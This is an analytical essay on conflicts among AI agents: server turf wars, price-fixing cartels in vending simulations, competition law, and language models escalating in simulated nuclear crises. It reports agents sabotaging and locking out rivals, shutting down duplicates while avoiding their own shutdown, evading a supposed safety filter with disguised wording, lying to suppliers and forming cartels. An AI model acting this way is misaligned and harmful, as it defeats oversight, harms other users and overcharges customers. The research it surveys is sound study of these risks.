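In the runs where agents broke out of the loop, they recognized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They then communicated through text files and commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes. They apologized in many of these notes. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a disguised background program.

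Agents also removed their malicious code, explained the clash and asked for a human to step in. Removing the code matters because a program that attacks automatically will keep attacking after the agent that wrote it has agreed to stop. A human can find out which language the organization wants, which three agents with different orders cannot work out among themselves. Some agents reached a truce without waiting for a human. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest, and in one of these the two losers gave up their users' tasks.

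Anthropic suspects that two things separate agents that reach a truce from those that don't. One is whether a model considers what the others want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this, and they behaved worst. Another experiment in the same publication fits this account. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, when the facts they all knew favoured the wrong one and the decisive facts were scattered among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Mythos 5, which had the 98% truce rate, was therefore also unusually good at using what other agents knew. This suggests a link, but the turf-war experiment didn't compare agents prompted to consider their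 rivals' goals with agents that weren't, so it can't show that considering those goals causes truces.

The other factor is willingness to stop. An agent that halts at every error message is no use for a four-hour job, so developers want agents that get past obstacles by themselves. Such an agent can easily treat a colleague's work as another obstacle. Anthropic wants models that work unsupervised but also defer to a human when they should, and it considers how to get both an open question.

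Anthropic also concludes that capability alone is not enough to make agents prosocial, meaning that they act with regard for other agents. Its main evidence is the lockouts, in which the Mythos models often won a conflict by force before making peace. The oldest models did worst overall and Mythos 5 nearly always made peace, so greater capability may well have helped with both winning conflicts and ending them by agreement. Successive Claude models also differ in how Anthropic trained them, so comparing them can't separate the effect of greater ability from that of better training. For deciding whether to train agents to leave such conflicts, the lockouts are the more worrying evidence, because a stronger agent can do more harm before it decides to stop.

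### A fight nobody planned

Two months before the experiment appeared, Anthropic had described a fight between agents that began by accident. The account is in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards. During internal use, a faulty set-up sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents in the same working directory. The agents were solving maths problems and none needed another to fail, but they shared files, tools and a cap on how many requests they could send.

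Many of the agents shut down others that shared these resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They used disguises and decoys, and wrote programs to shut down duplicates automatically. Some wrongly assumed that words in their reasoning were triggering a safety filter that stopped them, so they switched to a disguised vocabulary to get past it. Because they blamed a filter, they had no reason to look for a rival to make peace with.

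Mythos 5 later reached a truce in 98% of the August runs. The comparison is loose because the company was also using unfinished versions of the model in this period. Still, the case gives some support to the idea that peace depends on working out who the other party is and what it is trying to do. In the August experiment, agents could find a rival's backend on the server and infer its purpose. Here, the rivals were doing the same kind of work and conflicted only because they were using the same files.

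Anthropic found the case by automatically monitoring most of its internal traffic, including ordinary work and test runs. It calls such turf wars "very rare", less common than the other kinds of misbehaviour it found in 0.01% of the model's responses. That percentage is a poor guide to the risk because it counts every response, including those from agents with no rival to fight. It would be more useful to know how often agents fight when they share a workspace and get in each other's way, but Anthropic has not published that rate.

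Agents can also ruin a shared resource without attacking anyone. In another of the August experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent that stopped would only have given up its own small chance of a slot, so an agent that recognized the problem could not have solved it alone.

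### Other models and other workplaces

In each run of the turf-war experiment, all the agents were copies of the same Claude. That could make peace easier, because copies tend to find the same solution, as the sellers did when they quickly agreed on prices in the publication's pricing experiment. It could also make things worse, as when Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Neither result shows how a Mythos 5 agent would fare against one that has no interest in a truce.

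*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested other companies' models in a milder clash. Teams of 4 to 16 agents shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units in which AI companies measure the text a model processes. Each agent served a different researcher, and the researchers' jobs together exceeded the budget. In one example, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens and had 100 million. The agents could message one another, and their tools also let them cancel or shrink one another's jobs.

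Agents running on either of two GPT-5.6 models or on Qwen3.8-max did this without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did it an average of 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that Anthropic's results would not apply unchanged to other companies' models.

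The Opus 5 teams showed restraint but achieved only 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% when a single Opus 5 agent handled everyone's requests. Runs with unwanted interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without any. When a budget covers a third of what people want, somebody has to drop the less important jobs, and Paliskara and colleagues found signs that no agent took responsibility for this. Training an agent never to touch another's work would prevent this kind of fight but still leave much of the budget wasted.

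A priority ranking from outside the group, which the three agents fighting over one backend didn't have, helped more in a second test. Four agents each had to get a code change accepted before a deadline, but there wasn't enough time for all four. Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the best achievable value on their own. They reached 97% when every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent dropped the lowest-priority change at the start. Agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

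Some apparent disregard for others involved unread messages. In a third test, agents filled in a shared food order or booking for a group, and in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, one of them made a change that went against another user's explicit request. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only about half to two thirds of runs. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% honoured the request, compared with about 46% when they reran them without the check.

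The design of Anthropic's experiment also contributed to the scale of the sabotage. The researchers chose contradictory tasks, and the agents had broad permissions on the shared machine, including the power to revoke each other's access. Without that power, they could not have ended a run by force. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real deployments, but the 98% and the other results come from a single scenario. Because the scenario was repeated 120 times, chance is unlikely to explain Mythos 5's record, but the results don't show how the model would behave in a different dispute.

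Mythos 5 may also have suspected that it was being tested. Anthropic found that it considers this possibility somewhat more often than many recent Claude models do, although trying to suppress this awareness did not change its behaviour dramatically. The experiment also predates the models described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which the company released in November.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that left little room for such fights. A team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, and they claimed tasks through a shared database. Each had its own isolated machine, and an automatic filter checked every command before it ran. In earlier attempts, when about 100 agents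 shared a single machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power. Separate machines solved that problem for agents with a common goal, but they would not have helped the three agents in the turf war, whose users wanted the same backend in three different languages.

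## When does ending a price war become a cartel?

A truce between agents that share a server usually helps everyone who depends on the server. Sellers also benefit from ending a price war, but their customers then pay higher prices.

### Who gains from a price war

Suppose two sellers offer the same drink, and each drink costs either seller 10 to supply. Each of 100 buyers wants one drink and will pay up to 16. Buyers go to the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. A buyer's gain is 16 minus the price paid.

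| Price | Profit of each seller | Gain of all buyers | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| 10 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 9 | −50 | 700 | 600 |

When the price falls from 16 to 10, each seller loses 300 and the buyers gain 600. At 9, the sellers lose another 100 between them, which the buyers gain. The war is mutually destructive for the two sellers, who would both rather charge 16, but the total for buyers and sellers together doesn't change, because the same 100 people still get the same 100 drinks.

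Real buyers differ in what they will pay. Suppose another 20 people would pay 12 at most. They go without at 16 but buy at 10, gaining 40 between them, so the lower price now leaves buyers and sellers better off in total. Suppose a further 40 people would pay only 9.50. At a price of 9 they buy too, though each of their drinks costs 10 to supply and is worth only 9.50 to them. Compared with a price of 10, sellers lose 160 and buyers gain 140, so selling below cost wastes 20.

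A price war does more damage when it changes what is on sale. A price of 10 leaves sellers nothing to pay rent and other fixed bills. If both sellers close, the first 100 buyers lose the whole 600 each month. If only one closes, the survivor can charge 16. Six months at 9 would have saved those buyers 600 compared with a price of 10, and one month of monopoly would cancel that saving. How long the monopoly lasts depends on how easily a new seller can enter. A closure can be useful if the seller that leaves had higher costs.

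Quality can suffer too. If the sellers switch to a recipe that saves 1 per drink but makes each drink worth 3 less to the buyer, then on 100 drinks they save 100 and the buyers lose 300. Buyers who noticed would rather pay 10 for the better drink than 9 for the worse one, so this happens mainly with goods that people can't judge before they buy.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

A seller can escape the worst of a price war without anyone's agreement. When both sellers charge 9, each loses 50. If A raises its price to 10, it sells nothing and loses nothing, while B serves all 100 buyers and loses 100. A's move is like swerving in Chicken, and it doubles B's loss, which gives B more reason to stop.

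Getting from a low but profitable price to a high one is harder. If both sellers charge 13, each earns 150, but a seller that raises its price to 16 alone earns nothing, so it has reason to seek some assurance that the other will follow. Even when both charge 16, either could cut its price by a penny and earn nearly 600 in one round instead of 300.

The prospect of a price war stops the sellers from undercutting each other. If each seller would answer a cut by charging 10 from then on, cutting doesn't pay when the probability of another round is about one half or more, much as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A cartel therefore needs members who are willing to fight a price war as well as end one.

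Simple software can learn this pattern without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues had learning programs set prices for competing sellers, without telling the programs to cooperate. Each round, each program used the previous round's prices to choose one of 15 prices. It kept a running estimate of the long-term profit from each choice and usually picked the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random.

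Once their behaviour had settled, pairs of programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and over the next several rounds both prices rose back to roughly their earlier levels. The program that cut first usually lost more than it gained. With three or four sellers, the effect was weaker but still present.

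These programs would have scored very well on a test of ending price wars, because they stopped within a few rounds and returned to prices that were profitable for both sides. But the short wars were what kept the high price stable. The main reassurance at the time was that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, far too many for a live market, although a firm could train them in a simulation first.

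### Three rounds instead of hundreds of thousands

Language models can learn about price-fixing from their training data, so they don't have to discover it by trial and error. In August 2026, Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which each seller names a price and buyers favour the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each was to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent pointed out that wholesale was 10 for everyone, "so a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

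That correctly describes the sellers' position, and an agent trained to spot mutually destructive conflicts would presumably describe it the same way. The agent in this case had recognized the conflict and proposed a way out before the price war began.

After the private messages were removed, the agents still coordinated by following one another's prices on a public listings board and matching them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers with identical costs would also match to the penny under fierce competition, at a price close to 10. Matched prices suggest collusion only if they stay well above that, and Anthropic doesn't give the prices these agents matched at.

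### A year of selling snacks

Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives agents much longer to interact. It builds on the solo test described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers on the web, haggles with them by email, sets its prices and handles unhappy customers. Its instructions state that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

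In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored separately. In the July 2026 round, they knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, according to TechFeed. They could also report problems to a management address. Every report got the same reply, that somebody might or might not act on it, and nobody ever did. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's role in testing Claude models, quotes an earlier set of instructions that threatened the weakest earners with shutdown. The Arena therefore shows what models do when they are judged only on profit and nobody enforces any rules, but it can't show how often pricing agents would collude in a supervised business.

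Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel there in February 2026. According to the website Claude World, it recruited all three of its rivals, and the group charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the later Opus 4.8 colluded less and earned less. The next model went back to organizing cartels.

Claude Fable 5 faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the five Arena games that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers. Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains some but not all of the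 difference.

Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered offering a rival a price-fixing deal because "penny wars" were hurting them both, and noted that the deal could pass as "market stabilization". Fable 5 saw that both sellers were losing and looked for a settlement, which is what an agent should do in a fight over a server, but it gave no weight to the people buying the drinks. It also finished behind both rivals, despite the cartels.

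Claude Opus 5 went further, proposing or joining cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it also broke the most truces, with 11 across all runs, compared with two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Moonshot's Kimi K3. At one point Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but it later proposed price floors anyway.

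One truce in the July round lasted less than a day. The agents were all paying $1.50 for a bottle of water, and Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email but decided not to report it, because it considered the move competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked management to punish it. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes the episode.

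Broken truces like this one are hard to score. An agent that breaks a truce on a shared server restarts the damage. Here, the agreement harmed buyers, and Sol's betrayal got them a slightly better price. An agent that makes such a promise must either deceive a rival or overcharge customers, so its mistake is making the promise.

Reports disagree about how much money Opus 5 made in competition. TechRepublic gives its average as $11,182, but Andon Labs lists that figure under the solo test. These are the final balances that can be compared:

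| Model | Solo test | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 (July) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 (July) |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 (September) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 (September) |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 (September) |

Opus 5 therefore led the solo leaderboard at the time but came second in the July Arena round. Each of these models made less money competing against rivals than operating alone, despite the July cartels.

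None of the three models in the September games colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The three finished with a combined total of about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 for the three models in July, so agents can refuse cartels in the Arena and still make a good profit. The September models were newer and mostly better at the solo test, so their higher total can't show that honest pricing is more profitable.

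### What competition law forbids

Under American and European law, whether a price is legal depends more on how sellers arrived at it than on how high it is. The clearest violation is an explicit agreement to fix prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, and American courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal *per se*, so they won't consider whether the fixed price was reasonable. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

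Ending a ruinous price war is no defence to a charge of price fixing. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), large oil companies had bought surplus gasoline that small refiners were selling cheaply in a depressed market. The companies argued that they were correcting harmful competition, but the Supreme Court upheld their convictions.

Offering to fix prices with a competitor can be illegal even if the competitor doesn't accept. In 1982, American Airlines and Braniff were in a fare war at Dallas-Fort Worth when American's president phoned Braniff's president and proposed that both raise fares by 20%. Braniff's president recorded the call and didn't agree. There was no agreement to prosecute, but an appeals court ruled in 1984 that the proposal could count as attempted monopolization, because the two airlines together dominated the airport. An agent that emails its competitor to suggest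 a price floor is doing much the same thing.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU covers agreements and also "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition. Fines can reach 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent the agencies using it a message about capping discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that an agency took part in a concerted practice if it knew of the message and did nothing to distance itself. A firm whose agent reads a rival's proposal, says nothing and then prices accordingly could face the same presumption.

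Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is as responsible for the prices its algorithms set as for those its employees set. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested testing whether an algorithm's conduct is allowed by replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". Under this test, if Bob may not collect rivals' secret price plans and set everyone's prices, an algorithm may not either.

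Tacit price matching is mostly legal. The US Supreme Court stated in *Brooke Group* (1993) that firms do not break the law just by recognizing their shared interests and pricing in parallel. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the European court held that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains them. The programs in the 2020 experiment would probably have broken neither rule, although their customers would have paid nearly as much as under a cartel. The law allows tacit matching partly because a judge can forbid two firms to make a deal but can hardly order a shop to ignore a competitor's prices.

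Shared pricing software is harder to classify, and the rules have been changing. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, accusing it of using competing landlords' private data to keep rents up. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using such data to recommend current rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. But in August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

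Some states have gone further. Since 1 January 2026, California has banned using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others into following such an algorithm's recommendations. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. It is unclear how this would apply to two shops whose agents happen to run on the same language model. In the EU, a shared tool can amount to a concerted practice if competitors feed it sensitive information or know that it coordinates their prices, even if they never speak to one another.

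### A rule for pricing agents

These distinctions suggest a rule that developers could train agents to follow. An agent may decide on its own to stop selling below cost, but it must not negotiate with competitors to end the price war.

In the worked example, A's agent would notice that it was losing 50 a round at a price of 9 and return to 10. It would work this out from its own costs and the displayed prices, without writing to B. If B sent a proposal, the agent would refuse it in writing and tell its principal, which is also the safest course after *Eturas*. It would not threaten a price war or hint at future prices in messages meant for B.

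"Cost" here must mean the cost the seller can still avoid. A sandwich that expires tonight may have cost $3 to buy, but selling it for $1 is better than throwing it away. A new shop may also have good reason to sell at a loss for its first month. An agent that refused every sale below the purchase price would leave contests its principal had good reason to stay in.

The rule forbids agents to agree to end a price war even when it is about to bankrupt both sellers and leave a town without a shop. Competition law offers a partial remedy, because pricing below cost to drive out rivals can be illegal. In the United States, the victim must also show that the aggressor was likely to recover its losses later through higher prices. But a lawsuit is slow, and a small seller may fail before it ends.

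Asking the principal for permission doesn't solve the problem. In the server experiment, a human could decide which programming language the organization wanted, but a shop owner who approves a price floor is approving a cartel, and the people who would object are the customers. The agent needs to refuse the price floor even when its principal would gain from it.

General good behaviour doesn't seem enough to produce that refusal. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it described the model as its most aligned so far on an automated audit of behaviour. Opus 5 agents left one another's jobs alone in Paliskara and colleagues' shared-budget test, yet the same model proposed or joined a cartel in every Arena game. A model trained only on examples where peace is good could easily do the same. The training examples would need to include price wars in which the right response to a friendly offer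 is to decline and keep competing.

Even an agent that follows the rule perfectly might end up charging 16. Two agents can learn to match high prices and punish price cuts without communicating, so a ban on messages would not prevent this. Developers could test for it by forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, and checking whether the other cuts further than would maximize its immediate profit. Rewarding agents for the combined gain of buyers and sellers would do little to discourage high prices. With the original 100 buyers, that total is 600 at every price in the table, so a developer who wants low prices has to give the buyers' share extra weight.

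## Do language models back down in arms races and crises?

An arms race benefits few outsiders, whereas a price war at least gives customers cheaper goods. An arms race can also start even if neither side wants a war.

### The security dilemma

A state that buys missiles only to defend itself also becomes better able to attack. A neighbour that can't see its intentions buys missiles too, and the first state then has more to fear than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. An agent that locks its rivals out of a shared server to protect its own work puts them in the neighbour's position.

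In the 1930s, the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of arms, then each year:

- change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- change in *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The reaction rates *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side responds to the other's arms. The burdens *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost of each side's own arms restrains it. The grievances *g* and *h* are how much each side would add to its arms even if its rival had none.

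Suppose both sides start with arms levels of 20, burdens of 0.5 and grievances of 1. If both reaction rates are 0.4, each side's arms fall by 1 in the first year (8 − 10 + 1 = −1). If both rates are 0.6, each side's arms rise by 3 (12 − 10 + 1 = 3).

| Year | Arms of each side, reaction rate 0.4 | Arms of each side, reaction rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 19 | 23 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 38.3 |
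| 10 | 13.5 | 67.8 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 191.8 |

When both sides' rates are 0.4, their arms levels settle towards 10, and when both are 0.6, they never settle. In general, the race settles if *k* × *l*, the product of the two rates, is smaller than *a* × *b*, which is 0.25 here. One side can therefore stop the race without the other's agreement. If it lowers its rate from 0.6 to 0.4 while the other stays at 0.6, the product falls to 0.24, and the two sides settle at 90 and 110. If it lowers its rate to 0.2, they settle at about 5.4 and 8.5. In both cases, the side that lowers its rate ends up with fewer arms than the other.

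Starting early also helps. If both rates are 0.6 but each side has goodwill of 1 instead of a grievance, both sides disarm from a starting level of 9 but race from a starting level of 11.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers have put them in simulated crises to see whether they behave better.

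### Eight countries and fourteen days

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in which Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose among 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. As Elbaum and Panter recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Arms races developed even when the simulation began without a crisis. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers.

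Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking it to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others reduced the score by 28%. Tensions still rose over the 14 days in every version. The researchers didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so restraint may have made the calmer ones less successful.

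### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested more capable models in longer contests between two sides. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games in all. The players moved simultaneously. Each turn, they assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

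The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. Each had a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, but the models saw only the descriptions. Eight options were concessions, including a symbolic gesture of restraint and a ceasefire proposal, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 choices (6.9% of the total).

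At the top of the ladder, Gemini deliberately chose full-scale nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes pushed a nuclear-level move up by one to three rungs. For the options in between, Payne reports how high each model climbed, not how often it chose each rung. Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself:

| Highest level reached, at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
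|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full-scale nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Models sometimes de-escalated by returning to the start line or choosing a less violent action than before, but they never offered the other side anything.

### What the 95% counts

Accounts of the study differ on what its 95% figure measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to signalling in its headline but quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of battlefield weapons. His paper gives 95% for both. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. At least one side crossed the line that he labels tactical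 use in 20 of the 21 as well. The only game without tactical use was the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns and didn't go beyond signalling.

However, the label "tactical use" is too broad because it covers every option from 450 upwards, including threats to destroy cities at 850 and 950. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon. Even if nobody used one later in those games, at least 17 games (81%) involved real nuclear use. Most games therefore involved nuclear use, but 95% may be slightly too high. Payne told Axios that the models "routinely" crossed the threshold to use battlefield weapons (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

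Nuclear escalation rarely made the other side back down, though the reported figures differ. In his essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use, but in the paper, the 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, including signals. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

### Did the models or the rules cause the escalation?

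The rules gave players little reason to concede. Each turn, territory shifted from the side that acted less aggressively to the other, in proportion to the gap between their actions, so a player who made any concession lost more territory than one who returned to the start line. A big enough territorial lead won the game no matter what the fighting had destroyed. The scenarios also discouraged backing down. Players read in one that it would cause allies to defect, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

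A restrained player loses a contest like this, as GPT-5.2 did in all four of its no-deadline games against other models. The results show that these models will use nuclear weapons to win when the rules reward it. The game didn't include a settlement that was better for both sides, so the results can't show whether the models would turn one down.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to treating such simulations as wargames. A wargame puts people under pressure to learn how people decide, and Panda and Reddie call it a category error to expect the same from games between language models. We can learn about the models from such games, but not about how human leaders would handle a crisis. This is a strong objection to using the results in military planning. It matters less for deciding how to train AI agents, because that decision depends on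 how the models behave.

Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because of what they learned in training. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter others. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. A model trained on this material would have seen many more arguments for standing firm than for backing down. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as practitioners' judgement and didn't test it. They also attribute to Payne the idea that training on human ratings makes models escalate, but he argues that it probably made GPT-5.2 more restrained until the pressure became too great.

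League and Dawson (2026), two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result with different rules in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let the AI players choose their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear use followed. They ran each version only a few times and say that they can't separate the effect of goals from that of free-form moves. If goals are the cause, the players' restraint is not especially comforting, because an agent at work nearly always has a goal from its principal.

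Models also look more cautious when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time.

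The number of choices in Payne's games explains part of the contrast with his results. The games averaged nearly 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. That still leaves a large gap, and the contest itself seems to explain some of it, judging by GPT-5.2's behavior in both studies. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or use only 4.2 percentage points more often. Under some of Payne's deadlines, with an opponent taking its territory, the same model escalated almost to the top of the ladder.

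### A game with two moves

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, reduced the security dilemma to a choice between attacking and doing nothing. The outcomes ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the worst result for an agent was to be attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. In the basic version, two copies of the same model played for an unknown number of periods and couldn't communicate. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, by adding a third player, announcing that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting the agents send public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack:

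| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known length | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

An attack in the basic game isn't necessarily a mistake, because the instructions ranked the outcomes without giving numbers and didn't specify whether the rewards of peace added up from one period to the next. GPT-5 tended to reason that attacking ruled out the worst outcome. Sonnet assumed that peace would keep bringing rewards and that an attack would end it.

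A third player adds one more agent who might start a war. If the agents decided independently and each model were as aggressive as before, that alone would raise the overall rate of war from 65% to about 71%. Most of the remaining rise came from Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game but fought in 30% of the games with three players. It often reasoned about the danger that another agent would attack. The wars also got bigger, with all three agents attacking at once in 33 of the 65 games that ended in war.

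### Deadlines and horizons

Every game with a known length ended in war, although all versions had the same ten-period limit and only the agents' knowledge of it differed. The payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrate the logic. An agent gets 3 for each period of peace, 5 for attacking a peaceful opponent, and 1 if both attack. In period 10, there is no future peace to protect, so each agent attacks. In period 9, an agent that waits can therefore expect 3 in that period and 1 in the next, for a total of 4, while attacking a peaceful opponent immediately brings 5. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If both agents follow it, they attack in period 1 and get 1 each, when ten peaceful periods would have given each of them 30.

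Many agents wrote out this argument, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. In these games, an agent that reasons further ahead can do worse than one that doesn't if its opponent reasons the same way.

Payne's deadlines had a less uniform effect. Nine of his games had only a 40-turn maximum, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", and launched a tactical nuclear strike. Claude and Gemini were about as aggressive on average with a deadline as without one.

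Payne acknowledges that he can't isolate the effect of time, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, players read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another, that defeat would end their government. Chupilkin's comparison is cleaner because only the information about the game's length changed.

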